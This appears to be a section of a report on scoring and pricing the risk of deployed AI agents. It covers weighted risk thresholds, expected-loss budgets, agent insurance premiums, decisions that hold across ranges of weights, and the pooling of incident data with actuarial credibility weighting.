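Institutions that set their own weights also need their own thresholds. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) scores systems from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how quickly the system's own decision rules change. Each institution sets its own weights, but all share a provisional threshold of 2.5 for mandatory controls. In the paper's example, a trading agent that keeps learning scores 3 for autonomy, 2 or 3 for reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 3 for changing rules. If reversibility is scored 2, the agent's total is 2.6 when autonomy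 and changing rules are each weighted 0.3 and the other two 0.2. If an institution swaps those weights, the total falls to 2.4 and the controls are no longer mandatory. An institution could therefore avoid the controls by choosing convenient weights, even if it scored the agent honestly.

The Judge Card of Weng and colleagues reports separate scores, so a user can change the weights without running the test again. Weng and colleagues expect different applications to need different weights because the consequences of each kind of failure differ. They also propose learning the weights from later errors and checking them on fields not used to learn them. This check would test transfer directly, but someone would first have to record the errors.

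### Expected loss as a common unit

Money could replace arbitrary points as the common unit. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm and notes that this risk can change with deployment conditions even if the model stays the same. An expected loss of $50 means the same at the shop and the clinic if both estimate it well. Neither organisation would then need weights, but each would have to estimate probability and cost for itself.

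Chen shows that the same method of budgeting for possible losses leads to different limits in four kinds of work. The method reserves part of a budget for each action according to its possible loss, and the agent can act only while enough of the budget remains. For each kind of work, Chen found the smallest budget that let agents use half of the authority they asked for, counting more powerful actions more heavily. The last column divides that budget by the average budget needed to allow every action.

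| Work | Budget to allow half | Average budget to allow everything | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 289 | 520 | 0.56 |
| Online retail | 576 | 400 | 1.44 |
| Airline bookings | 1,014 | 1,032 | 0.98 |
| Database changes | 6,457 | 9,602 | 0.67 |

The raw budgets differ by a factor of 22, although the database figure is uncertain because Chen elsewhere puts it above 8,000. Dividing by the full budget, much as AURA divides by the total weight, narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. A limit set at 60% of the full budget would allow more than half of the authority in refund work and less than half in retail. Chen's comparison is small, with only five refund scenarios and 30 recorded runs each for retail and airlines.

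Agent insurance gives companies a practical reason to make such estimates. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that combines risk assessment, underwriting and compensation in each transaction, so that users get a guarantee instead of a promise about the model. The premium can still be set too low. Xu and colleagues calculated a premium in this style of $3,732 for the production migration, well below their own estimate of the expected loss, $6,453.

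Judgements about weights can return inside a price. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest this outline:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × shared-risk charge) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give an expected loss. The system features are traits associated with higher risk, even when their effects can't be measured precisely, so an underwriter has to decide how much weight to give each one. The sector term makes an agent in financial services more expensive to insure than the same agent managing retail inventory. If the severity estimate already includes the higher cost of financial mistakes, multiplying by a sector factor could count that cost twice.

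Trout and colleagues recommend testing each system instead of relying on industry averages, because two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways. Repeated tests under normal conditions can be used to estimate how often the agent fails, and deliberate attacks show how bad a failure could be. These tests provide evidence specific to a new deployment before anything has gone wrong.

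Expected loss works less well for harms without a price. A leaked home address may cost the shop nothing if the customer never finds out how a stalker got it. An insurer can reasonably ignore a loss that nobody can claim, but a shop that cares about its customers would have to put a value on the harm itself, which brings back the disagreement about priorities.

### Decisions that survive a change of weights

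Organisations that can't agree on exact weights may still agree on limits. Suppose several accept that reversibility matters at least as much as blast radius, blast radius matters at least as much as data sensitivity, and no dimension should have more than 60% of the weight. Infinitely many sets of weights meet these conditions, but the highest and lowest values of a weighted sum can always be found among four of them. These four, with weights in the order reversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity, are equal thirds, (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

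| Action | Range of totals | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | 0.4 to 3.0 | Goes ahead, except at exactly equal weights |
| Edit a version-controlled file | 1.4 to 2.0 | Goes ahead |
| Email a customer | 5.0 to 6.6 | Automatic check |
| Run a migration on a production database | 8.2 to 8.5 | Person |

The shops could share these decisions without agreeing on one set of weights, as long as they use the same scores and thresholds. The clinic puts 60% of the weight on data sensitivity, which is outside the agreed limits. The migration still ranks above reading a record or editing a file there, as it would under any non-negative weights, because it scores at least as high on every dimension.

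The same kind of test can show that a guarantee depends on the exact weights. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the product of impact and autonomy a weight of 0.6, and state that an agent with the maximum of both always reaches the top tier, whatever tools it has. If the tier boundaries stay at the same percentages of the maximum score, this is true only when the weight is at least 0.55. At 0.5, such an agent with no tools on record scores 25, and the top tier starts at 26.25. A bank that adjusted the weights slightly could lose the guarantee without noticing.

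The choice of threshold sometimes matters less than one would expect. *NEXUS* (2026) trains a risk score for agents' plans and adjusts it to match the observed rate of unsafe plans, so that a score of 0.3 should mean a 30% chance that the plan is unsafe. Thresholds of 0.30 and 0.10 gave the same overall detection result as thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70. If few actions score between two thresholds, a company can copy either one safely. But the test set had only about 64 artificial cases, and *NEXUS* uses the score mainly to escalate doubtful plans, while other parts of the system do most of the detection. A company can check whether the choice matters for its own agents by counting how many of their actions score between the copied threshold and the one it would otherwise choose.

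### Pooled incident data

Few companies have enough incidents to fit their own weights, but many companies pooling their incidents might. Trout and colleagues urge insurers to build a shared database that records the type of system, how the company deployed it, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and the cause. They point to aviation, where anonymous industry-wide reporting has improved safety. Insurers could add costs from their private claims, since public databases of AI incidents rarely if ever include exact dollar amounts.

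Pooled incident reports may lack the detail a company needs to set local weights. Reviewers of the proposal warned that a reporting scheme detailed enough to be useful could burden the companies that must file reports. The suggested compromise is to record general types of failure and leave out details specific to each field, but a company often needs those details to judge whether an incident elsewhere resembles its own situation. A list of incidents also omits the actions that went well, so the incident database would need to record how much agents are used as well as the harm they cause. Ten deleted databases could mean a high risk if agents ran 1,000 migrations, or a low one if they ran a million.

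The data would also age quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, and warn that models built on past claims will lag behind. Weights fitted to last year's incidents may reflect agents that few companies still use. Three providers also supply the AI models for over 80% of deployments, so a single faulty update could cause hundreds of similar incidents that are of little help in estimating how often such faults occur.

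Actuaries have a standard way to combine pooled and local records, known as credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × pooled rate, where Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of local cases and k reflects how similar the deployments are. Suppose 1% of migrations fail across all companies, but the clinic has had two failures in 50, or 4%. If k is 150, Z is 0.25 and the clinic's estimate is 1.75%. The clinic's own records count for more as they grow. The clinic should choose a smaller k if its agent differs greatly from the others in the pool, and it should discount its old cases whenever it changes the model, the tools or the safeguards.
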